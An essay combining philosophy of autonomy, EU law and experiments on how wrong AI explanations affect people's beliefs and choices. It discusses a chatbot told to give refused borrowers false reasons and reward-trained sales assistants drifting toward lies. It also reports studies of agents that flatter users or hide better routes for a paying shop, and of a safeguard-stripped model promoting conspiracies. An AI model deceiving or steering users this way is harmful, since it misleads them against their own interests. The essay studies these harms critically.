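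Any requirement of this kind must allow for the fact that everyone is wrong about many things. Killmister (2015), in *Autonomy Under Epistemic Limitations*, starts from this fact and notes that people have only limited control over what they believe, and that old beliefs can keep influencing their actions even after they learn the truth. The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson argues that false beliefs don't matter to autonomy unless they came from deceit, since nobody has true beliefs about all her options.

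Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, replies that this doesn't follow. If some false beliefs are harmless to autonomy, others may still destroy it, just as finding a white swan doesn't rule out black ones. A man who agrees to a vasectomy without understanding that it will leave him infertile hasn't decided on it autonomously, even if nobody lied to him. Pugh calls such beliefs decisionally necessary, and he proposes a test to identify them:

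1. Take the person's aim, her circumstances and her false belief.
2. Look at nearby possible worlds, meaning ways that things could easily have gone.
3. Ask whether there is one in which she has the same belief and still achieves her aim.

If there is, the false belief isn't enough to explain her failure. If there isn't, her ignorance kept her from doing what she was trying to do, and Pugh concludes that it undermined the voluntariness of her decision.

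A person can pass the test and still fail to achieve her aim. In an example that Pugh takes from Killmister, a woman tries to kill a man by hitting him with a crowbar, and he survives. She could easily have succeeded with the same beliefs, so she was autonomous. A patient who suffers a side effect that had less than a one percent chance of occurring is in the same position, because in most nearby worlds the treatment would have worked as she expected. But someone who pours herself a glass of tap water to quench her thirst, not knowing that it is contaminated, can't achieve her aim by drinking it. Pugh holds that she isn't wholly self-governing, although her belief was reasonable.

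This is a good answer to Taylor's objection about success. A woman who buys the brand-name medicine to cure her headache gets what she wanted, so not knowing about the generic doesn't make her less autonomous. But the answer depends on how we describe her aim. If she wanted the cheapest cure, she failed, and her false belief explains why. Seamus likewise failed to warn the police about monsters but did report the animals that had frightened him. Pugh notices this problem in the contaminated water case, where the woman succeeds if her aim was just to get the liquid to her mouth. He says her real aim was to relieve her thirst. That seems right, but a person's real aim won't always be so easy to identify.

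The test's result also depends on which facts one holds fixed. Pugh says that a patient whose unusual body makes a rare side effect certain isn't cut off by her ignorance, because in nearby worlds her body is normal. By the same reasoning, one could say that the tap water is clean in nearby worlds. The two examples seem to follow different rules, and the test needs a principled way to choose between those rules. The borrower's case is clearer. As long as the lender's formula and her file stay the same, declining the job leaves her at 16 points, however determined she is to look steady.

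Pugh offers the test only as a sufficient condition, so other kinds of ignorance might undermine autonomy too. On his account, philosophers disagree about false beliefs because some ask only whether a person reflected on her desires and endorsed them, while others also ask whether she understood what she was doing well enough to pursue her aims. Only the second group will think that some false beliefs undermine autonomy.

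Hadisi (2024), in *Autonomy as Practical Understanding*, makes knowledge even more central. He argues that a merely voluntary action requires a true belief about what one is doing, a fully intentional one requires knowledge of it, and an autonomous one requires understanding. This makes autonomy an achievement, whereas for Taylor a failed attempt still counts. But Hadisi also insists that typical human actions must reach some level of autonomy, which is possible because he treats understanding as a matter of degree. This fits the borrower fairly well, since she understood that she was declining a job and why she wanted the loan, but not how the two were related.

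### Honest mistakes by AI systems

When a chatbot unintentionally invents a reason in answer to an ordinary question, it is closest to the honestly mistaken physician among Taylor's examples. The user remains fully autonomous on the Revisionary View, but on the Standard View her autonomy suffers whenever the answer hides a deal-breaker. Pugh would ask whether the mistake kept her from what she was trying to achieve, regardless of anyone's intentions.

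Pugh calls some honest statements deception, in a broad sense. He describes a physician who tells Maurice, a man with motor neurone disease, that his condition will make him weaker but that he will be kept "as comfortable as possible". Maurice concludes that the disease isn't very serious. The physician said nothing false and may not have meant to mislead him, but Maurice can no longer connect his values with his options. A chatbot could give the same gentle answer. The answer would contain no false claim and name no wrong cause, so it wouldn't count as an inaccurate explanation. A system that never gave inaccurate explanations could therefore still leave people in Maurice's position.

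Pugh also thinks people are partly responsible for forming true beliefs, and that ignorance can sometimes be a person's own fault. Patients hand much of this responsibility to their physicians, who know much more. Someone who asks a chatbot about her symptoms may do the same, although the chatbot doesn't have a physician's duty to her. If the answer is wrong, how much she is to blame depends largely on whether she could have checked it.

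A wrong answer may also be worse for autonomy than no answer. Arnon Keren and Ori Lev, whose view Taylor contrasts with his own, argue that false beliefs reduce autonomy but ignorance doesn't. If they are right, a chatbot that guesses wrongly about why the lender refused someone reduces her autonomy, while one that admits it doesn't know leaves it unchanged. The Standard View and the Revisionary View, however, both treat ignorance and false belief alike.

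Many errors in deployed systems aren't quite honest mistakes, because the company that runs the system knows about them. Suppose a lender learns that its chatbot often gives refused applicants the wrong reason, but does nothing because a repair would be expensive. It doesn't care what the applicants do next. The lender is like the lazy physician, so on Taylor's view it hasn't usurped anyone's autonomy, even if thousands of people act on the wrong reasons. This is perhaps the hardest consequence of his view to accept, though he can still criticise the lender for carelessness.

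### Systems that steer, and people who use them to deceive

Now suppose that the lender sells expensive loans to people it has refused for ordinary ones. It instructs its chatbot to tell them, falsely, that their work history was the reason, so that they will give up on disputing their files and buy the expensive loan. Even if the chatbot has no intentions of its own, the lender intends to influence what its applicants believe and decide. It uses the chatbot as a lying physician might use a false leaflet. If an applicant buys the loan as a result, her case meets Taylor's conditions, and she has lost autonomy.

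She may have understood the terms of the expensive loan and been wrong only about an alternative, her chances of getting the ordinary loan. In that case, on Taylor's account, she consented but not autonomously, like the person whom Jenny tricked into dating Jill.

A system can also steer people without anyone choosing the falsehoods. A company might train an AI sales assistant by rewarding it for every loan it sells. If false explanations sell more loans, training will favour them, though no employee wrote them or perhaps even read them. Someone who thinks the trained system has intentions could say that it usurps the customer's decision. Otherwise, the answer depends on the company's intentions. The company certainly intends people to buy, but so does every honest shop. Taylor's question for the physicians helps here. The company resembles the lazy physician if it would correct the falsehoods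 as soon as a customer asked about them, and the liar if it would defend them because they sell.

The Standard View has less trouble with the case of the sales assistant, because on that view intentions don't matter. For the same reason, it can't explain why deliberate deception seems a greater affront to autonomy than an accident. Pugh explains the difference by comparing a person's life to a ship. A captain may lose control because she is lost or because a usurper has taken the helm. Either way, she can't steer where she wants to go, but the usurper also subjects her to someone else's will. Similarly, a chatbot's accidental error leaves the borrower lost, while the lender's lie also subjects the borrower to the lender's will.

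Pugh adds that a deceiver will often work to keep the truth from coming out. After an accidental error, a person may still have chances to come across the right answer, but deliberate deception leaves fewer. An AI system built to steer people could be particularly effective at keeping them from the truth because, unlike a printed leaflet, it could answer each doubt as a person raised it.

### What remains of the argument

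How far wrong explanations threaten autonomy depends on what replaces line 3. If missing any deal-breaker is enough, as on the Standard View, the threat is enormous, but so is the threat from every better bargain a person never heard of, which makes the view too broad. On Taylor's view, the line should cover only decisions that somebody else set out to control. Unintended hallucinations then don't threaten autonomy, however common they are, and their harm lies in failed consent and bad outcomes. The danger to autonomy comes from people who use false explanations to control others' decisions, and perhaps from AI systems, if they can have such intentions.

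Killmister and Pugh support an intermediate view, that a person loses some autonomy when a false belief leaves her unable to reach her own aim. This view is imprecise, because whether she counts as unable depends on how one describes the aim and what one holds fixed. But it avoids Taylor's objection about success, and it explains what went wrong for the borrower better than the other two views do. Taylor is right that she made up her own mind to turn down the job. But she had no chance of getting the loan that way, and she would have kept trying as long as she believed the explanation.

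## What accurate explanations allow a person to do

The borrower who blamed her job changes made a careful plan that had no chance of working. With a better explanation, she could have planned around the lender's rule, contested the refusal, corrected the record behind it, or learned how such decisions work before she applied elsewhere. These exercises of agency matter even on Taylor's view, since a person who fully directs her own decisions still needs good information to get what she wants.

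The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on uses like these. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reports that her 2022 argument starts from a right to informed self-advocacy. This includes being able to present one's interests to those who decide. It also includes looking forward, to find a way through a system of rules towards one's goals, and looking back, to hold someone to account for a mistake or an injustice. In outline, the argument is:

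1. People have a right to advocate for themselves, on an informed basis, when others make important decisions about them.
2. To do so, they must be able to work out what to do next and to challenge mistakes.
3. They can't do either well without knowing the reasons for a decision.
4. So they have a right to an explanation.

The argument holds only if the explanation is accurate, although this condition is unstated. Someone who receives the wrong reason will plan around the wrong rule and challenge the wrong thing.

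Buijsman finds related arguments in other philosophers. Vaassen holds that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. Chan holds that doctors can't respect a patient's autonomy without being able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. Lazar argues that organisations that use AI systems to exercise power over people owe them explanations if that power is to be legitimate. None of these arguments depends on explanations leading to better decisions. It would matter whether people could influence the outcomes even if the outcomes were the same.

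General information about a system does not replace explanations of its decisions, because a system can be acceptable overall and still get one person's case wrong. A sceptic about line 3 might suggest such information as a less demanding alternative to explaining every decision. A lender could publish what its system is meant to achieve, how often it is right, what biases it has and how well its complaints procedure works. Buijsman, who has proposed a scheme of this kind, thinks it would help people object to a system as a whole, but the borrower would gain little from learning that the lender's formula predicts most defaults correctly.

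### Three replies to the borrower

Her score was 16, and she needed 20. What she can do about it depends on what the lender tells her.

Suppose it tells her, "You missed two payments." This accurately reports why it turned her down, but the record it relied on is wrong. She knows she paid on time, so she asks to see her file, disputes the two entries and has them removed. Her score rises to 20, and she gets the loan.

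Suppose instead that it gives her a plausible but unfaithful explanation, "You haven't been in your job long enough." She stays in the same job at the same pay for two years and applies again. The formula ignores length of employment, so her score is still 16. If she had started the job recently, she also had nothing in the reply to dispute. The two entries stay in her file, and the next lender will see them.

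Suppose the lender gives both the reason and its source: "Your file lists two missed payments, which a card company reported in March and April." She can ask the card company about the account and learn that it belongs to somebody else. With the first reply, she had to rely on her memory. A less confident person might have assumed she had forgotten two bills, resolved to be more careful and stayed at 16. Knowing the source would help even if the entries were correct. She would learn that the debt was hers, drop the dispute and look for another way to reach 20, such as a job that pays 8 thousand more.

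"You missed two payments" is more useful to her than the sentence about her job, even though the first is false and the second may be true. A faithful report of a false premise can therefore serve a person's agency better than a plausible but unfaithful explanation. It does so here because the error is about her own life, which she knows better than the lender does, and because someone can correct the file. If the false premise had been a statistic about her neighbourhood, she might have been unable to recognise the error, and the faithful reply could have misled her as badly as the unfaithful one.

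An unfaithful explanation can also help by luck. If she is told that her savings are too low, she might take a better-paid job to save more, and her higher income would raise her score. But she would credit her savings, and because of that mistake she could be refused the next loan. A faithful explanation that included the weights would let her work out her score before each application. She would know, for example, that one missed payment lowers her score by as much as 4 thousand of income raises it.

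The borrower's problem has a real counterpart in NarxCare, a system used in American medicine. It uses a patient's whole history of medication purchases to estimate whether a patient who asks for opioid painkillers might be addicted to them. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) notes that this history can include painkillers the patient bought for a pet. The purchases are real, but the system has no information about why the patient made them. A patient who learns that these purchases raised her estimated risk can explain that she has a sick dog, but if she hears only that she seems to be at high risk, she doesn't know what she needs to explain.

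A person can accept the facts behind a decision and still object to its reasoning. A loan applicant who missed two payments could argue that the lender penalises missed payments too heavily, or that it should ignore those missed during a hospital stay. Buijsman points out that people can correct an entry if they have access to the data, but they can't answer an argument without knowing what it was. One proposal lets people suggest a different rule and test it against the system's own. Buijsman doubts that this would work for an opaque system, because nobody knows exactly where its current rule sets the cutoff.

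### Autonomy within a field of skill

The loan officer also needs to know when to question the system. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez write about professionals in her position and their autonomy within a single field of skill. A doctor, for example, might lose some control over her diagnoses but run the rest of her life as before. This kind of autonomy has two components. One is skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the field. The other is authentic value-formation, the capacity to form values and preferences about the field that are genuinely one's own.

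Competence can suffer immediately, because AI systems usually fail without any visible sign. People can see when a shovel is broken, and a radiologist who sees that a patient isn't holding his breath during a scan pauses it because the image would be inaccurate. But an image classifier that relies on colour may label another bright yellow object a banana, and its output will look normal. Confidence scores don't solve the problem, since tiny changes to an image can make a classifier assign high confidence to a badly wrong label. Skilled people normally switch between using a tool fluently and stopping to examine it. Without signs of failure, they can't tell when to switch, so they trust the system too much or too little.

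Competence can also decline over years. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers, and about how to do tasks unaided, as they relied more on AI systems. In another study, auditors who had worked mainly with audit software performed audit tasks less well than equally experienced colleagues. Students who reviewed one another's work with an AI tool gave concrete, relevant suggestions, but their comments became shorter and more generic when the researchers took the tool away. Buijsman and colleagues concede that this last result isn't strictly a loss of skill, because the study didn't follow the students for long. It may only show that the quality of the earlier comments came from the tool.

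They don't think every loss of skill is worth preventing. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but this rarely matters because calculators are extremely reliable and their serious failures are easy to notice. A programmer may gladly give up some ability to write code unaided if she produces better programs with help. The loss is more serious when a person's job is to catch the system's mistakes and she is losing the skill to do so.

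The threat to authenticity is harder to measure. Philosophers disagree about what makes a change of values authentic, so Buijsman and colleagues adopt a minimal condition, that the person must at least be able to become aware of the change. Otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. In one experiment they cite, people wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from a language model that the researchers had biased for or against it. Their posts tended to follow the model's bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own view, and only 30% when it contradicted their view. A doctor who used a biased system every day might likewise come to share its priorities, but this extrapolates from opinions about social media, and Buijsman and colleagues present such lasting shifts as a hypothesis.

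Current methods of producing explanations have done little to improve users' decisions in experiments. Buijsman and colleagues therefore recommend changing the whole way people and systems work together, and they propose four kinds of measures.

The first is to give users "defeaters", pieces of information that count against relying on an output. Software can warn a user that a case is unlike anything in the system's training data, or that a veterinarian prescribed some of the painkillers in a patient's history. Such warnings would help the doctor more than the loan officer, because nothing in the borrower's file looks unusual. The officer has to learn from the borrower why the file should be doubted, and the borrower can explain this only if she knows what the file says.

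The second measure is to give the person and the system separate tasks, so that the person isn't just checking the system's work. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a possible cancer, the patient had further tests. More cancers were found with less work, and the radiologists kept practising their skill. In cars, a system can nudge the steering wheel and change the pressure of the accelerator while the driver keeps driving, and her reactions don't slow down.

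When people and systems must share a task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest that people should regularly do it without help, much as pilots train to keep up their skills. This approach has not been tested for AI systems. To protect authenticity, they recommend "positive friction", meaning small interruptions that make users stop and reflect, and systems that adapt to each user's values. But a system that adapts to a doctor's values may also adapt to her mistakes, which is close to sycophancy.

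Even a good explanation and a well-timed warning don't help someone who can't act on them. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises may be labelled overprescribers, and they risk losing their licences or being prosecuted. A doctor who knows that the painkillers were for a dog may still refuse to prescribe, because agreeing with the system is safer for her.

### Whether accuracy is enough

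Suppose one medical system finds 95 of every 100 tumours but nobody can explain its results, while another finds 90 and comes with good explanations. Choosing the second would miss five more tumours in every 100. The ethicist Alex John London made an argument of this kind in 2019. As Buijsman reports it, London pointed out that doctors have often used effective treatments without understanding why they worked, and that people are poor at explaining their own decisions. He saw no reason to hold AI systems to a higher standard. Where medicine doesn't understand the underlying causes, preferring explanations to accuracy can leave diseases undetected and expose patients to unnecessary tests.

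Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose from a reliable system that nobody can explain. A system that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces wouldn't count as reliable by their standard, even if it scored well on tests, because experts know that facial structure isn't a reliable sign of criminality. Krishnan responds to the worry that an unexplained system might discriminate. She argues that anyone who can see how its results are distributed across groups can detect a bias, and often reduce it, without knowing how the system works.

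Buijsman thinks all these arguments rest on an idea of justice that John Rawls illustrated with criminal trials. A trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, even if it sometimes fails. If the same is true of decisions made with AI systems, the best system would seem to be the most accurate one.

In reply, Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter. The outcome for a patient or applicant usually depends on a person who reads the system's output and decides, so a more accurate system doesn't guarantee more accurate decisions. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. When the advice contradicted them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases.

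Too much trust can be just as harmful. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI systems. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and spent less time and effort on the task. In a hypothetical example, if the weaker system makes 25 mistakes in 100 cases and an alert recruiter corrects 16 of them, 9 remain. If the better system makes 15 mistakes and an inattentive recruiter corrects 3, 12 remain.

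The recruiters' results show that accuracy isn't enough, but they don't show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman admits that the evidence on that is mixed. When researchers showed people which features had mattered most to a system, or what change would have altered its output, their decisions hardly improved. He replies that these people didn't understand the system any better, since they couldn't predict its outputs for new cases. On his reading, the studies tested poor explanations and leave open what good ones would do.

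That reply needs other evidence to support it, because otherwise any failed explanation could count as a poor one. Buijsman also cites studies in which explanations designed to make a particular answer easier to check did reduce overreliance. In another experiment, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on it more, and still did after its answers became less accurate.

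His other reason is that when a mistake comes to light later, an organisation that knows why the decision went wrong can correct it and try to prevent similar ones. Sometimes the cause is easy to guess, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but subtler errors are harder to diagnose. Buijsman concedes that an explanation might not make them easy to repair, because engineers often have few ways to change a system's behaviour other than retraining it.

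He also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite all these problems, people who care only about outcomes have no grounds to reject it. London's argument therefore still holds where someone has measured the final decisions and found them better, which the system's accuracy alone can't show.

Buijsman would resolve the dispute by requiring an explanation of the decision, but not necessarily of the system. One tool for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and further tests to doctors, who make the diagnosis themselves and can explain it using the test results. At a health insurer, a system automatically pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. An employee who rejects a claim can then give the claimant the reasons.

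A lender could copy the insurer by approving high scores automatically and having an officer assess everyone else from the beginning. The officer could then explain the refusal to the borrower and listen to her answer. But the officer would be reading the same file, so unless the borrower learned about the two entries, she could receive a faithful explanation of a human decision that was as wrong as the formula's.

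### What the law requires

European courts have dealt with a case much like hers. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK, because the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit. A Vienna court saw clear signs that this information was false, because the company had actually assessed her as unable to afford the contract.

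The Vienna court asked what such an explanation must contain and whether CK must be able to check it. An expert had told the court that CK would need her data, the formula, the value the company gave each item and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her verify all this, he wanted the company to add a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year.

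In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, as under the US rule about the factors that a lender really scored. If the real assessment differed from the one the company described to CK, the company must explain how it reached the real result.

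The Court's reasons resemble Vredenburgh's. People have a right to contest an automated decision, and they can't fully use that right unless they understand why the decision went against them. The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement. But whoever uses a system must still explain it, however complex it is. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. The borrower, for example, could be told that she would have scored 20 without the two missed payments.

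The judgment treats the accuracy of the data as a separate matter. A different part of the same article gives a person access to her data, so she can check whether they are correct. Together, the two rights come close to providing what the third reply does in the loan case. The borrower learns from the explanation that missed payments lowered her score, and she can see from her file that two of them aren't hers. She has a further right to have them corrected.

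The Court didn't adopt the expert's list or give CK a general right to enough material to test the company's explanation herself. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the disputed information to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A court or authority will therefore sometimes be able to check more of an explanation than the person it is meant for. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the national court still has to decide the case.

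The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which can include a credit score even when the lender employs a loan officer. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held in an earlier case, a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with someone.

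Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, goes further in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The article doesn't expressly require the explanation to be accurate, although it is hard to see how a false account of a system's role could be meaningful.

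It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed many of its rules. The EU AI Act's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions, so on its face the article already applies. But the exceptions include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the law firm DLA Piper gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems listed in the annex, including those that control access to essential services.

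A refused applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the annex, which already lists the lender's system. The lender could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027. The wording supports both readings, so the GDPR gives the applicant the safer claim until a court chooses one or the rules apply.

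## How wrong explanations change beliefs and later judgement

According to the argument about autonomy, inaccurate explanations make people believe falsehoods, and some of these falsehoods change their decisions, as happened to the borrower who turned down a better-paid job. Experiments can test both claims. They can also test whether a wrong explanation makes a person worse at judging similar cases by herself, a harm not covered by the argument. A person can suffer any one of these harms without the others, so evidence of one isn't evidence of the rest.

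### False reasons for news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, had 589 people in the US judge 20 news headlines each. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict and could then change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. The verdict was only a label ("This is true" or "This is false") for 289 participants, while the other 300 also got an explanation.

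The researchers generated the explanations by giving GPT-3, an early language model, a headline and having it complete the sentence "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". They then selected the explanations that fitted the headlines best and checked their truth and logic by hand. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. An explanation counted as deceptive if it argued for the wrong verdict, regardless of intent. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation cited a nationwide bus tour for an abortion campaign as support.

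The same team's 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, has 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings because it also includes people who judged trivia instead of headlines. The published version includes only the headline group and its 11,780 ratings. The main results for headlines are the same in both.

Adding up the terms of the published regression gives these average ratings:

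| Feedback from the AI system | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Most of the effect came from the wrong label. Adding a wrong explanation moved the ratings another quarter of a point in the wrong direction, just enough that people found false headlines slightly more believable than true ones. But their average rating for false headlines, 2.64, was still on the "false" side of the scale, so the average participant was left in doubt rather than convinced. The paper's text gives larger figures for what the explanations added (0.32 and −0.72), but each is a single term in the regression, and the full difference includes other terms.

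The explanations made no significant difference to ratings of trivia, such as whether the black box in a plane is black. Wrong labels alone were enough to make people rate false statements higher than true ones, with averages of 3.48 and 2.43. Perhaps the labels were enough because people had weaker opinions about trivia to begin with.

The paper's title also claims that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones. Honest explanations moved headline ratings by 0.39 points on average, and deceptive ones by 0.68. (The text also gives a difference of 0.40 for true headlines, but the regression table shows that this figure is for the trivia.) The larger shift is weak evidence that falsehoods are more convincing, because an honest explanation will often agree with what a person already thinks, leaving less to change. The researchers also hadn't included this comparison in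 the plan they registered before the experiment.

### Bad logic, careful thinkers and trust

Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict. One headline in the experiment reported that the American news channel Newsmax planned to expand to profit from support for Donald Trump. GPT-3's explanation for classifying the headline as true was that Newsmax had supported Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Even if both claims were correct, they wouldn't show that Newsmax planned to expand, so the explanation is invalid.

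Deceptive feedback increased belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less when its explanation was logically invalid, but validity made no significant difference for true headlines. Readers were probably less persuaded by the invalid explanations of false headlines because a reader can notice that a reason doesn't support a conclusion even if she knows none of the facts. Checking the logic doesn't help her when the reasoning is valid but a premise is false, as in the lender's "You missed two payments".

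The finding about logic is less secure than the main result. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations came with different headlines, some of which may have been harder to believe. The regression table also lists all 11,780 ratings, although the analysis should have covered only people who saw explanations. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments, but they didn't test whether this helps.

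The researchers tested whether careful thinkers were harder to mislead. They used the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people stop to question their first answer. In a typical question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Earlier research had found that people who do well on this test are better at recognising false news. In this study, a high score gave no significant protection against wrong labels or wrong explanations, though a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed because each person answered only three test questions.

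People who said they trusted the AI system were more easily misled by its labels. Someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average rated a false headline that the system had labelled true about a third of a point higher than someone with average trust did. The additional effect of explanations was about the same for distrustful people as for trusting ones. But participants reported their trust after the task, so some may have trusted the system because they had already believed it.

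Danry and colleagues also found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable were slightly less inclined to believe false headlines with wrong labels, but this advantage mostly disappeared when an explanation came with the label. They suggest that such people may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines, which is a stronger conclusion than their coefficients support.

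### Routes that served somebody else

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, studied people's choices rather than their ratings, since a rating doesn't show what a person would do. They imagined a shop owner who pays a navigation service to send drivers past the shop, even if the drivers would prefer another route. On each map, fifty participants chose among several routes between two points, each marked with its travel time. An AI agent then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and they chose again.

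The researchers built the agents' explanations from earlier findings about how people respond to explanations, and drew from each finding a way to mislead them. People prefer explanations that are selective, compare one option with another, and sound like conversation, and they pay little attention to statistics.

Agent A wrote a long text about topography, traffic signals and the directness of routes, which was all true but too general to support the recommendation. Agent B compared the recommended route only with slower ones and left out any that were as good or better. Agent C gave general formulas for calculating travel time from distance and speed, assuming that few people would examine them. Agent D flattered the participants, telling them for instance that the red route was a "testament to your discerning taste".

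Agents A and B changed people's choices more than 43% of the time, compared with 15% for Agent C and 18% for Agent D. Of the 50 participants, 44 switched at least once. A and B were also the most popular agents. When the researchers asked which agent participants would install in their own car, 40% chose A and 38% chose B, while only 12% wanted none.

Masters and colleagues then tried Agent X, which also recommended a route in its own interest but gave no explicit explanation, only a standard table that ranked the routes by speed. People changed their choices 10.7% of the time. Some people probably change their minds just because they are asked a second time, so 10.7% is a better baseline than zero. But the gap between Agent X and the others can't measure the effect of explanations alone, because the table also made the fastest route easier to find.

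Agents A and B could mislead people without stating anything false about the roads. In the imagined case, the service recommends the route because it passes the shop, so their explanations, which give a different reason, would still be inaccurate. The participants had the travel times in front of them, so those who switched weren't necessarily wrong about how long the journey would take. They may have assumed that the agent knew something the map didn't show.

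The experiment was small, nobody drove anywhere, and choosing a slower route had no consequences. The figure of 44 out of 50 includes people who switched only once. But the results show that an explanation with almost no relevant content can change a choice that someone has just made on their own.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

An AI system can also give a wrong explanation for a right answer. Following the answer then does no immediate harm, and any harm appears later, when the person has to decide alone. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) looked for such harm in an experiment led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology.

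In one experiment, 160 people in the US sorted photographs of buildings into three styles: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Everyone read a description of the styles and classified six buildings without help. They then classified twelve more in one of four groups of 40. One group had no help. The other three saw a correct label from the language model GPT-4o, either alone, with a correct explanation or with a wrong one. Finally, everyone classified six new buildings without help and described each style in their own words. Guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

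The wrong explanations mentioned features that were visible in the photograph but belonged to another style. For example, one might call a building Art Deco because of its strict symmetry and evenly spaced windows, which are more typical of Georgian architecture. Another language model graded the participants' own descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters.

| Help with the twelve buildings | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, unaided | Score for descriptions |
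|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Label only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Label and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Label and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Even while the AI system was helping them, people who received wrong explanations classified fewer buildings correctly than people who received correct ones, although both groups saw the right label every time. The wrong explanations evidently led some people to reject correct labels.

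Spitzer and colleagues predicted that wrong explanations would also leave people worse at classifying buildings on their own, but the data didn't confirm this. The group with wrong explanations did almost as well afterwards as the group with labels only. It scored nine percentage points below the group with correct explanations, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, and nearly seven of the nine points were already there before anyone received help. The two groups improved by similar amounts, 11.2 points with wrong explanations and 13.7 with correct ones. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports "impaired procedural knowledge", meaning a reduced ability to do the task.

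The paper also cites the drop in performance when the AI system was removed. Performance fell 23 points with wrong explanations and 22 points with labels only, so the drop seems to come from losing the advice and not from the bad reasons. A dozen correctly labelled pictures are useful practice, which may be why people improved despite the wrong explanations.

The descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had seen wrong explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only labels with no explanation, and this difference was statistically significant. They also scored lower than the other two groups, but those differences could be due to chance.

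This could affect later decisions even if a person's unaided answers seem fine at first. Suppose a loan officer learns from a system's wrong explanations that frequent job changes count against applicants. As long as the system supplies correct verdicts, she approves and refuses the right people. But she may apply that rule when the system is out of service, or defend it when an applicant disputes a refusal, even though the system never used it. Spitzer and colleagues tested a less demanding situation. Their participants took about 15 minutes, had little experience of architecture, and received explanations that were either all correct or all wrong, whereas real systems mix the two.

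### Belief, action and competence

A larger set of experiments shows how much belief and action can differ. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as effective at both raising and lowering belief.

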